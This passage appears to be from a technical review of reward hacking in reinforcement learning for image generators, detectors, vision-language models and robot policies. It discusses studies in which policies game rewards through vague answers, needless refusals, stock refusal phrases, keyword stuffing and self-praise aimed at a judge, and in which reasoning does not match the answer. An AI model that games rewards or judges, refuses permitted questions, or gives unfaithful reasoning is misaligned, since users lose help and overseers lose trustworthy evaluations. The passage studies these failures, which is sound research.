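Training on UnifiedReward's scores made pictures unnaturally dark. Judging by the published examples, switching to win rates greatly reduced this. On UniGenBench, however, win rates account for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point improvement over ordinary UnifiedReward training, and the other 5.1 points came with the change of judge. With eight pictures per prompt, comparing them in pairs raised the time spent computing rewards from three seconds to seven per training step.

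### Which findings apply to detectors and restorers

An image generator can usually find a picture that has a higher preference score than a good one, for example by making the colours stronger. When a detector is asked for a single box, the annotated box already has the maximum IoU of 1, and moving away from it can only lower the reward. Long periods in which the score rises while quality falls should therefore be much rarer for detectors. Changes in saturation and style also don't apply to boxes.

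However, a fixed rule does not protect qualities it leaves out, and this should apply to both kinds of model. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), people checked pictures from a generator trained on a GenEval-style reward. For prompts that specified a position, a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time, while a set of eight from the original model included a correct picture for only 52% of those prompts. The training therefore taught the generator what the rule measured, but He and colleagues' results show that the same kind of reward can damage picture quality. VLM-R1's detector similarly learned to score well on mAP while adding boxes that did not count towards the metric.

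Some safeguards suit detectors less well than generators. GARDO's bonus for unusual outputs encourages variety, which is valuable in a generator. A detector should give much the same answer each time it processes a photograph, so the bonus could favour badly placed boxes. Win rates would discard useful information, because a box with an IoU of 0.90 would get the same credit for beating a box at 0.89 as for beating one at 0.10. They make more sense when the reward comes from a judge whose scores have no fixed meaning. The drawback of a KL penalty should also apply to detectors, especially when the starting model is poor at the task.

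Image restoration is closer to generation and has shown similar failures. *FinPercep-RM* (2025), which studies how to enlarge low-resolution photographs, reports that general image-quality scores gave high rewards to pictures with local artefacts. In *DiffusionReward* (2025), over-optimised face restoration produced stylised faces in some cases and recurring blemishes in others. Unlike most generators, restoration models can often train on damaged pictures whose originals are available. *RIRF* (2026) combines pixel-by-pixel accuracy against these originals with a reward for reducing visible damage. A model that replaced a blurred face with a more attractive stranger's would then lose accuracy, even if people preferred the new face.

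## A controlled experiment on reward hacking in vision-language models

Hong and colleagues trained one image generator on four rewards. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment on models that interpret pictures, varying the reward, model size and training algorithm. They used versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

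In the main task, the model has to decide whether to answer a question about a picture. For example, it should explain how to clean a knife in a photograph but refuse to explain how to hurt someone with it. The questions come from four public safety benchmarks. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled each question's risk and wrote the reference answers. Benign questions got a helpful answer, risky ones a short refusal, and ambiguous ones an answer followed by a safety note.

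Each version of Qwen3-VL went through SFT on 2,439 examples, then GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The main runs used only benign and risky questions, 649 for GRPO and 320 for testing.

### Three rewards for the same task

The outcome-only reward depends mainly on the question's risk label and on whether the model refused.

| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
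|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A program counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unable to". A reply that apologised and then gave dangerous instructions would therefore earn the 3 points for refusing.

Yao and colleagues chose reward values to encourage too many refusals. Refusing instead of answering gains 6 points if the question is risky and loses 3 if it is benign, so refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of risk is above one in three. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so refusing everything would earn slightly more than answering everything.

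The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for responses of more than five words, regardless of content. A helpful 100-word answer to a benign question scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.6, while a vague ten-word remark scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.5. The policy can therefore increase its reward by giving shorter answers, even when it doesn't refuse.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds a term for matching the reference answer:

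keyword term = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

If the reference has 25 different words and the response uses nine of them, the share is 0.36 and the term is 1.8. This reward also gives more points for answering an ambiguous question than for refusing to answer it. It still doesn't check the response against the picture, whereas the evidence-aware reward does so by adding points for naming visible things.

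### Four measures, worked on ten invented answers

The judge, or oracle, is Qwen3-VL-235B, which receives the picture, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. In one test, it labels the trained model's answer as reward hacking or not. In another, it scores the answers from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10.

The ten answers below are invented, with rewards computed from the outcome-only formula. "Before" means after SFT but before reinforcement learning.

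| | Change in the answer | Reward before | Reward after | Hacking | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful → vague | 0.6 | 1.5 | yes | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | Helpful → vague | 0.6 | 1.5 | yes | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | Needless refusal → shorter refusal | −1.7 | −1.5 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Needless refusal, unchanged | −1.5 | −1.5 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Helpful → needless refusal | 0.6 | −1.5 | yes | 8 | 1 |
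| 6 | Helpful → shorter, still helpful | 0.6 | 1.0 | no | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | Helpful, unchanged | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Helpful → fuller | 0.8 | 0.6 | no | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | Dangerous → correct refusal | −3.9 | 3.0 | no | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | Correct refusal, unchanged | 3.0 | 3.0 | no | 9 | 9 |

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Share of the trained model's answers that the judge labels as hacking | 5/10 = 50% |
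| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, counting only answers whose reward rose | 3/5 = 60% |
| Reward-oracle gap | Average change in judged quality | −5/10 = −0.5 |
| Worse rate | Share of answers with lower quality than before | 3/10 = 30% |

The hacking rate is based on a judge's check for generic replies, needless refusals and stock phrases, and does not depend on the reward. The judge's instructions do not mention dangerous answers to risky questions, so the hacking rate could miss those, although the quality scores should reflect them.

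Yao and colleagues use the newly rewarded failure rate to separate failures that training created from those already present before it. Answer 4 was a needless refusal before training and did not change, so its reward did not rise and the measure excludes it. If failures are more common among the answers whose reward rose (60% in the example) than among all answers (50%), the reward favours failures. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards.

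The separation is imperfect because the measure does not account for whether the earlier answer was sound. Answer 3 was already a needless refusal, and it counts as a new failure only because it became shorter. Training did create the failure in Answer 5, but the measure omits it because its reward fell.

Answer 5 also raises a problem for the paper's explanation that needless refusals are the main failure under the outcome-only reward. For a benign question, a refusal earns a lower reward than any answer within the 256-token training limit. New refusals of benign questions that the model used to answer therefore can't explain a high newly rewarded failure rate, though vague answers could. A more direct measure would be to have the judge label the earlier answers too and count those that changed from sound to hacking, which here are answers 1, 2 and 5.

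### The effect of size and of a better reward

The first three columns of results below give the hacking rate under each reward. The last two give the reward-oracle gap and the worse rate under the answer-aware reward.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware | Gap, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
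| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose during training while its judged quality fell, ending 0.98 points below the SFT model's. This is over-optimisation by the usual definition. Larger models hacked less, but most of the improvement came by 8B. The 8B and 32B models differed by only two or three answers out of 320.

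The 32B model still lost 0.64 points of quality under the outcome-only reward, and the judge scored 54.9% of its answers lower than before. The judge labelled only 18.3% as hacking, so at least 36.6% of the answers became worse without being labelled as hacking. The penalty of 0.01 per word may explain many of these, because it encourages short answers even when the policy correctly chooses to answer.

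The answer-aware reward raised average quality at every size. The 2B model trained with it improved slightly, while the 32B model trained with the outcome-only reward got worse, so changing the reward mattered more than a sixteenfold increase in size. However, even in the best case, the 32B model with the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of individual answers were worse than before.

Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. Yao and colleagues attribute the increases to the design of the rewards and not to harder data. This explanation fits the outcome-only reward, which gives a higher score for refusing ambiguous questions. It fits the answer-aware reward less well, because that one rewards answering them, yet the hacking rate rose almost as much. Harder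 questions probably account for some of the increase.

In a separate test on reading charts, the 2B model earned reward only for using the required format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold, and judged quality declined. This is good evidence that learning the format taught the model little about charts. The 4.7-fold increase is a poor measure of how badly the model hacked, though, because it partly reflects a low starting point. A rise from 0.20 to 0.94 is 4.7-fold, but a rise from 0.50 to the same level would be less than twofold.

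### Three algorithms and one stock phrase

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a reward that depends only on the response, not on the question or the picture. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" scores 5 points. Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scores 1, everything else scores −1, and responses longer than 15 words lose further points. They trained the 2B, 4B and 8B models on 500 questions.

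GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes (2B, 4B and 8B). REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, had rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, the lowest rate of all. Yao and colleagues call GRPO the most resistant to hacking overall.

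They attribute GRPO's better result to its division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of eight answers contains the stock phrase and receives a reward of 5, while the other seven receive −1. RLOO gives the successful answer an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO gives it about 2.6, and would give it the same advantage if the reward were 500. Both methods used the same β for the KL penalty, so the penalty is also weaker relative to the reward under RLOO.

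For DAPO, they credit the separate limits on how much an answer's probability can rise or fall, which they think can help larger models keep their answers varied. Their published settings list only one limit, 0.2, so it is unclear whether the two limits differed in these runs.

The comparison mostly measures how fast each algorithm learned a harmful reward. A policy that always used the stock phrase would be right on the risky questions and wrong on the benign ones, so its hacking rate would roughly equal the benign share of the test set. RLOO's nearly constant rate is consistent with a policy close to that limit. GRPO gained reward most slowly, at least in the 2B runs, and might have reached the same point with longer training.

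A fairer test would compare the algorithms at equal reward. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning had similar true scores at the same proxy score. If the same is true of GRPO and RLOO, choosing GRPO delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. An algorithm that learns slowly would also take longer to benefit from a good reward.

### Why checking for keywords backfired

The evidence-aware reward produced more hacking than the answer-aware one at every model size, even though it included information about the picture. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B had listed the objects, people and actions visible in each training image, about 19 on average. The reward then added

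0.75 × √(share of listed words that the answer mentions) − 1.6 × (share of the answer's content words found in neither the list nor the reference)

Suppose the list has 16 words. An answer has 20 content words, of which four are on the list, 11 are in the reference and five are in neither. It scores 0.75 × 0.5 − 1.6 × 0.25, or about −0.03. If the policy adds the other 12 listed words to the end, the first term rises to 0.75. The penalty for unmatched words shrinks because they now make up five of 32 words instead of five of 20. The new total is 0.50, and the extra words add a length penalty of only 0.12. The policy gains about 0.4 points by adding nouns that may be unrelated to the question.

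The formula can also penalise accurate descriptions. "Saucer" counts as unsupported if the list and the reference say only "plate".

For charts, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge instead of the word list. The judge adds 1 point if the picture supports the answer's main claims, adds 0.25 for partial support and subtracts 1 for none. They instructed it not to count a stock refusal as grounded merely because it lists detected objects. With this check, the hacking rate on charts fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

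They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of visual information, and say that only the verifier differed between the two tests. But the task also differed, and the model that graded answers during chart training also served as the oracle, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with that particular judge. The effects are also small. On safety questions, the keyword check added between seven and eleven hacking answers out of 320, although the increase at all four sizes is more convincing than any one of them. Running both verifiers on the same task would be a much better test.

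A policy can also exploit a model used as a judge. *Vero* (2026), an open training recipe for visual reasoning, used such a judge to score open-ended answers. It reports that in early runs the policy inflated its scores by praising its own responses. Strict instructions to penalise such remarks stopped this.

A verifier that scores well on a standard benchmark may not be reliable either. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two small reward models on different kinds of altered captions. The two had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. When the researchers retrained a reward model on the policy's own mistakes, it became better at selecting captions without hallucinations but scored lower on every reward benchmark. The policy's own outputs are therefore a better test of a verifier than a fixed set of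 examples.

### How far the results extend

The oracle is a larger version of the model it judges, and another Qwen model wrote the reference answers and assigned the risk labels. If these models have similar standards for what to refuse, answers that match those standards will score as higher quality, even if those standards are wrong. Zou and colleagues found that judges of this kind also tend to prefer more informative answers, so the oracle may have underrated answers that training had shortened. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may inherit the judge's biases, but they did not check the labels against human ratings.

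*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a text task in which explicit rules determine each decision, so a program can compute exactly which of a model's stated reasons affect the outcome. In every replication run, training on a more lenient check lowered true reward compared with training on the exact score. This result supports Yao and colleagues' account of weak verifiers and doesn't rely on a judge model.

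Results from Qwen models may not carry over to other families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found it unexpectedly difficult to get models to hack coding problems through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. If the same is true for image tasks, a study of Qwen3-VL could understate reward hacking in other model families.

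Deciding whether to refuse is also very different from drawing boxes or masks. A detector cannot earn reward by giving the same refusal for every image, and misplacing a box changes its IoU. The findings apply more directly to assistants that answer questions about pictures. However, the rewards came from hand-written rules or an automated judge, not human preferences, so Yao and colleagues avoid the term RLHF. Their experiment does not test a reward model fitted to human choices, such as the one that missed hallucinations in LLaVA-RLHF.

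### The missing over-optimisation curve

No published study appears to plot both a perception model's proxy reward and its true performance against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did for language models. Pinto and colleagues came close, but they plotted their detector's reward and mAP against training steps, and computed both from the same annotated boxes.

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) also tracked a model over training steps, using GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. During training, Xu measured how often the model's answer stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers was between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then rose to 91% within roughly a dozen steps. The curves for two random seeds were almost identical. Xu interprets the rise as the model learning to ignore the video.

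To counter this, he subtracted a penalty λ whenever an answer was correct and did not change after shuffling. The table shows the level each run settled at.

| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

The effect of fifty steps with λ = 1 also depended on when they began. They lowered the unchanged share to 60% if they began before the sudden rise, but left it at 78% to 88% if they began after the behaviour was established.

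Xu argues that accuracy fell by 21 points because the penalty removed gains that came from the shortcut. Some of the fall may instead be real damage, because the reward can favour a wrong answer over a correct one. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same after the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1. But if the question is what colour a car is, the order of the frames is irrelevant and a good model should give the same answer after shuffling.

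The closest match to Gao and colleagues' curve comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the policy proposed N short action sequences, and they used a simulator to choose the one with the best predicted safety and progress. They added errors to this simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in object positions, and scored the same choices with an accurate simulator.

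In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. By the best-of-n formula, the KL divergence per decision rose from about 0.8 to 3.3. With the faulty simulator, the robot almost never completed this task, but with the accurate one it always did at high N.

Khattar and colleagues chose this example because it showed a strong effect, and each point is based on ten episodes. Across all 60 test cases and three kinds of error, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for the accurate simulator. On average, faulty scores therefore reduced the benefit of more candidates but did not reverse it.

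A curve of overall success could also hide an increase in a particular kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and these failures by only 1.6.

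Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Most other failures made little progress and scored low. Under a KL penalty, the factor e^(reward/β) applies here as it did to the strawberry answer in the LLaVA-RLHF example, so outcomes that score well above the others become more common. The policy began with about 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If these scored 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20 (invented values) and β were 0.5, the shares would become 28%, 21% and 51%, with both successes and wrong drawers increasing.

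KL divergence would not have revealed the problem, since Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-drawer failures. A useful curve for a perception model would therefore need to track specific kinds of error as well as an overall score. For a detector, these could include boxes drawn where there is no object and objects missed in crowded scenes.

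## Correct answers with reasoning that does not match the image

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they give a box or an answer, but the usual rewards depend only on the format and the final output. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the model used the image or guessed from the wording of the question. Counting false boxes and missed objects would not reveal this fault.

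Suppose a model is asked the colour of a bus in a picture of a London street. "Red" is correct for most such pictures, so a model that ignores the picture gets almost as much reward as one that uses it. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as common in models that handle images and text, and attribute it partly to rewards that depend only on the final text.

A box is harder to guess, because its coordinates depend on where things are in the picture, but the reasoning before it can still be wrong. Suppose a user wants something to cut out a paper star, and the picture shows scissors and a bread knife on a table. The annotated box around the scissors measures 40 by 20 units. The policy writes that the knife can cut paper, then draws a box of the right size around the scissors, one unit too far to the right. The intersection over union (IoU) is 780/820 = 0.95. Another sampled answer names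 the scissors and draws the same box. If the reward is IoU alone, GRPO gives both answers the same advantage. If that advantage is positive, training reinforces all of both answers, including the word "knife" in the first.

### When a wrong reason matters

Reasoning is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, and training can improve one while making the other worse. If a model's reasoning names a knife but the model correctly draws a box around scissors, that is strong evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Naming the scissors would be only weak evidence of faithful reasoning, because the model could still have placed the box in a way its reasoning does not describe.

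A robot arm that closes on whatever is inside the bounding box only needs the box to be correct. If its grip also depends on the object's name, wrongly calling the object a "knife" could cause an accident. A blind person who hears the explanation read aloud gets the wrong name as part of the answer. The danger is greatest when someone uses the reasoning to decide whether to trust the result, as a doctor might with a model's description of a scan. A false description could make a wrong diagnosis look well supported.

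Shortcuts can also cause wrong answers when the images differ from those in training. A policy that always answers "red" when asked the colour of a London bus fails on one painted green for an advertisement, and a test set with few such buses would not reveal the problem.

### Right box, wrong object

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, measured mismatches like the one with the scissors, using photographs from head-mounted cameras. In their task, the user describes a need, such as somewhere to sit, and the model must draw a box around an object that meets it.

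Sun and colleagues call this fault thinking drift, and count it whenever a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 but the wrong object label. The model learned in SFT to write this label beside the coordinates. They use the label as a proxy for the object chosen in the reasoning, and do not grade the reasoning text itself.

The model was a version of UniVG-R1, an earlier grounding system, rebuilt on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It first learned from reasoning written by a larger model, then trained for 500 steps using GRPO with rewards for IoU and format. The table gives shares of 10,000 test examples, and the last row is the difference between the first two rows.

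| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 61.36% | 62.73% |
| Correct box, wrong label | 4.01% | 4.98% |
| Correct box, correct label | 57.35% | 57.75% |

Box accuracy rose by 1.37 points, but the share of answers with both parts right rose by only 0.40.

Sun and colleagues stress that 15.8% of the 539 newly corrected boxes had the wrong label, compared with 6.5% of correct boxes before GRPO. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the reward, because examples that the model first got wrong also tend to be harder to label. The paired counts are better evidence. Drift, meaning a correct box with the wrong label, appeared in 229 examples and disappeared in 132, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In 144 of the 229, the box was correct before and after training, but the label went from right to wrong. IoU does not depend on the label, so only the KL penalty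 discouraged such changes.

### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Sun and colleagues' remedy, Rita, adds two rewards to those for IoU and format:

thinking reward = average probability of each token in the annotated answer, given the model's reasoning

consistency reward = (IoU − 0.1) × thinking reward

To compute the thinking reward, the method keeps the policy's reasoning, replaces its answer with the annotated one, and calculates the probability the policy assigns to each token. If the annotated answer is "scissors", reasoning that settles on the knife should make that answer less probable. The method does not need annotated reasoning.

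Suppose the thinking reward is 0.80 when the reasoning names the scissors and 0.70 when it names the knife. These values are invented, and the totals leave out the format reward.

| Reasoning | IoU alone | IoU + consistency | IoU + consistency + thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, good box | 0.95 | 1.63 | 2.43 |
| Knife, good box | 0.95 | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| Scissors, box misses | 0 | −0.08 | 0.72 |
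| Knife, box misses | 0 | −0.07 | 0.63 |

With the consistency reward but no thinking reward, correct reasoning scores slightly below wrong reasoning whenever the box misses. This may help explain why the consistency reward did not work on its own. Adding the thinking reward fixes the scoring, because the two terms then sum to the thinking reward times (IoU + 0.9), and IoU + 0.9 is always positive. In the results below, "both" means a correct label and a correct box.

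| Rewards | Label, typical requests | Both, typical | Label, unusual requests | Both, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 83.7 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| IoU + consistency | 83.1 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 54.0 |
| IoU + thinking | 85.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 55.6 |
| All three | 86.6 | 63.7 | 75.0 | 56.5 |

The full reward raised label accuracy by about three points and the share of answers with both box and label correct by just over two. These gains do not establish that drift fell, because better boxes may account for some of them, and the comparison does not include box accuracy for the matching IoU-only run. After full training, 65.2% of boxes were correct and 60.1% of answers had both parts correct, so about 5% still paired a correct box with a wrong label. The share was the same in the UniVG-R1 run without the new rewards, though the two models had different training before GRPO.

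Using the annotated answer was essential. When the researchers scored the probability of the policy's own answer instead, final label accuracy on typical requests was 0.6 points lower than in the IoU-only run. A policy can assign high probability to an answer that agrees with its reasoning even when both are wrong.

A policy could still exploit the thinking reward by writing likely coordinates into its reasoning or by naming the object without giving a reason, since either could make the annotated answer more probable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not ensure that the reasoning uses specific details of the image.

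### Self-correction with the answer in hand

Reasoning might be more useful if the model could look at its own bounding box and correct it. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* tests this with Qwen3-VL-4B. A program draws the model's box on the picture in red, and the model looks at the result and writes a correction. This cycle runs twice, giving three boxes per picture. The researchers trained one version by SFT on corrections written by a larger model, and trained another further with GRPO.

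The original model boxed 79.6% of 505 test objects correctly. The table shows how accuracy after training depends on which of the three boxes counts as the answer.

| Box used | SFT | SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| The last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| The one where movement becomes small | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one the model rates most likely correct | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| The one closest to the annotated box | 82.0 | 82.0 |

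The apparent gain of 2.4 points in the last row, or about 12 pictures, depends on using the annotated answer to choose the best box, and a user doesn't have that answer. Every usable rule for choosing among the revisions did worse than keeping the first box. An earlier version of the paper reported only the best-box figures and concluded that the method worked.

GRPO reduced the damage mainly by making the model change its boxes less. The reward depended mainly on the final box, so a policy with a good first box could earn a high reward by repeating it.

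The researchers first tried a six-part reward covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, but it was unstable, and its scores varied widely between groups of samples. Some of the terms cancelled out, perhaps because improvement requires the box to move while convergence, judging by its name, requires it to settle. Rewarding improvement can also favour a poor first box, which leaves more room to improve. Rewarding the final IoU removes that incentive. The policy did learn to give poor first boxes when the SFT examples began with artificially displaced ones, though the researchers attribute this to imitation.

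The trained models' confidence that their own boxes were correct correlated only weakly with the boxes' IoU (about 0.22). In another test, the researchers replaced the red box with the annotated one, so the picture showed the correct answer. The average IoU of the next box rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 for the SFT model and from 0.67 to 0.68 after GRPO. When the researchers inserted a wrong box instead, the average fell to 0.55 for the SFT model and 0.61 after GRPO, but the models didn't follow that box either.

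The models wrote as if they were examining the red box, but its position had little effect on their corrections. The earlier text still contained the first box's coordinates, so the models may have relied on that text when it disagreed with the picture. The study covers one model family and only two revisions, so a separately trained checker might do better.

### Answering from the description alone

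Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, reward a model for writing a description that contains what it needs to answer. Training has two passes:

1. The policy sees the picture and the question, then writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. A correct answer earns 1.
2. The same model sees the question and the description, but not the picture. If it answers correctly, the description earns 1.

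Both passes also have a small format reward. GRPO computes advantages separately for each pass, so a correct answer in the first pass does not make up for a useless description.

Compared with rewarding only answers on the same data, the method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 47.1% to 48.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 50.7% to 52.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues also measured a language shortcut rate, the share of questions that the model answers correctly but that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cannot answer from the description. They report that this rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger one. A plain average of the seven listed rates falls from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and stays at 8.7% for the larger. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the larger model's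 rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4%.

These figures are weak evidence that the larger model relied on the picture more. The rate is also an imperfect measure, because a model may answer using a detail that it left out of its description.

The policy sees the question when it writes the description, so it can put a guess at the answer in it. In the bus example, it could write "a red bus" without using the picture. The second pass would then answer "red", and both rewards would be 1 whenever the guess was right. The reward depends on whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, not on whether the policy got it from the picture. False details that do not affect the answer do not lower the reward either.

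Because the same model writes and reads the description, training could also favour phrases that lead it to the right answer but mean little to other readers. Having a different model, such as Gemini, read the description could expose that problem but not lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues' survey describes another method, DoGe, in which the model analyses the picture before it sees the question. This makes it harder for the model to fit its description to a guess, but it must describe more of the picture.

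### Checking perception before reasoning

In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested perception with separate questions. They first examined errors on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and found that ordinary GRPO substantially reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors, such as misread labels, almost unchanged.

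PEARL uses GPT-4.1 to write a checklist of simple questions for each training problem. For a geometry problem, these might ask for the length of a side or the label of an angle. The policy answers the whole checklist five times, and its perception score is the average share of correct answers. If the score is zero, PEARL skips the reasoning update for that problem. Otherwise it multiplies the reasoning advantage by the score, up to a maximum of 0.5. The policy also receives a reward for its checklist answers.

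With four questions, there are 20 checklist answers. If only one is right, the score is 0.05 and the reasoning update runs at a twentieth of its usual strength. Once ten are right, further correct answers make no difference to the update. The gate therefore stops training only when no answers are right, and the scaling weakens the update when one to nine are right.

The table shows average scores on six reasoning benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as Zhang and colleagues added each part.

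| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| GRPO on final answers | 44.2 |
| + checklist reward | 45.8 |
| + new example filter, no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| + gate and scaling | 47.9 |

The gate and scaling account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained over ordinary GRPO. When the researchers set the checklist reward's weight to zero, apparently with the gate and scaling still in place, the average was 44.8. Direct practice at perception therefore seems to matter more than blocking updates. Vision-SR1 scored 42.1 in the same comparison, below ordinary GRPO, although its 3-billion-parameter version scored higher than GRPO (37.2 against 34.8).

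PEARL's perception score measures whether the model can perceive the relevant details, but not whether a particular answer used them. The score comes from separate answers and is the same for every reasoning sample on a problem, so a sample that reads the diagram correctly receives the same multiplier as one that guesses the same final answer.

Some checklist questions may also be answerable without the picture. GPT-4.1 derives them from the original question and answer, and the policy sees them all at once, so the wording of one could reveal the answer to another. A policy that learned the most common answers would usually pass the gate. Because a short checklist might miss much of the scene, Zhang and colleagues also tried a longer one based on detailed descriptions, which lowered the average from 47.9 to 45.5. Running the checklist with the picture removed would directly test for guessing.

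### Why grounding stays uncertain

Some training techniques also affect grounding differently from how they affect language models. One reason is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Entropy fell very low in the model trained on reasoning tasks but stayed high in VLM-R1's grounding model, especially for box coordinates and for the names of objects in the reasoning.

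An image has many bounding boxes that are nearly as good as the best one, whereas a mathematics problem may have only one rewarded answer. For a target of 100 by 100 pixels, moving each edge one pixel in or out, or leaving it alone, gives 3⁴ = 81 boxes, all with an IoU of at least 0.96. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets only 1.2%. Small annotation errors make it even harder to tell which box is best.

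Reinforcing an output that is already likely concentrates probability on it and lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely output spreads probability out. In grounding, the boxes with high advantages are often individually unlikely, so GRPO does not produce the usual entropy collapse.

Unlike uncertainty among 81 almost identical boxes, uncertainty between "scissors" and "knife" is harmful. Li and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the answer carries over into the reasoning. The IoU reward may also contribute, because it does not directly reward the correct name.

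Developers of reasoning models often add a reward for entropy to keep the policy exploring. When Li and colleagues tried this with InternVL3-8B, accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard grounding test, fell from 91.7% to 1.3%. With another technique from reasoning models, which adjusts the advantage according to entropy, the model scored 92.4%. Language-model techniques can therefore transfer to grounding, but one meant to prevent entropy collapse may do harm where no collapse occurs.

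Lowering entropy is not a general solution either. Li and colleagues' method, which changes the advantage of good answers according to how unlikely they were, improved average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points across three models. The chosen settings lowered entropy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B but raised it for InternVL3-8B.
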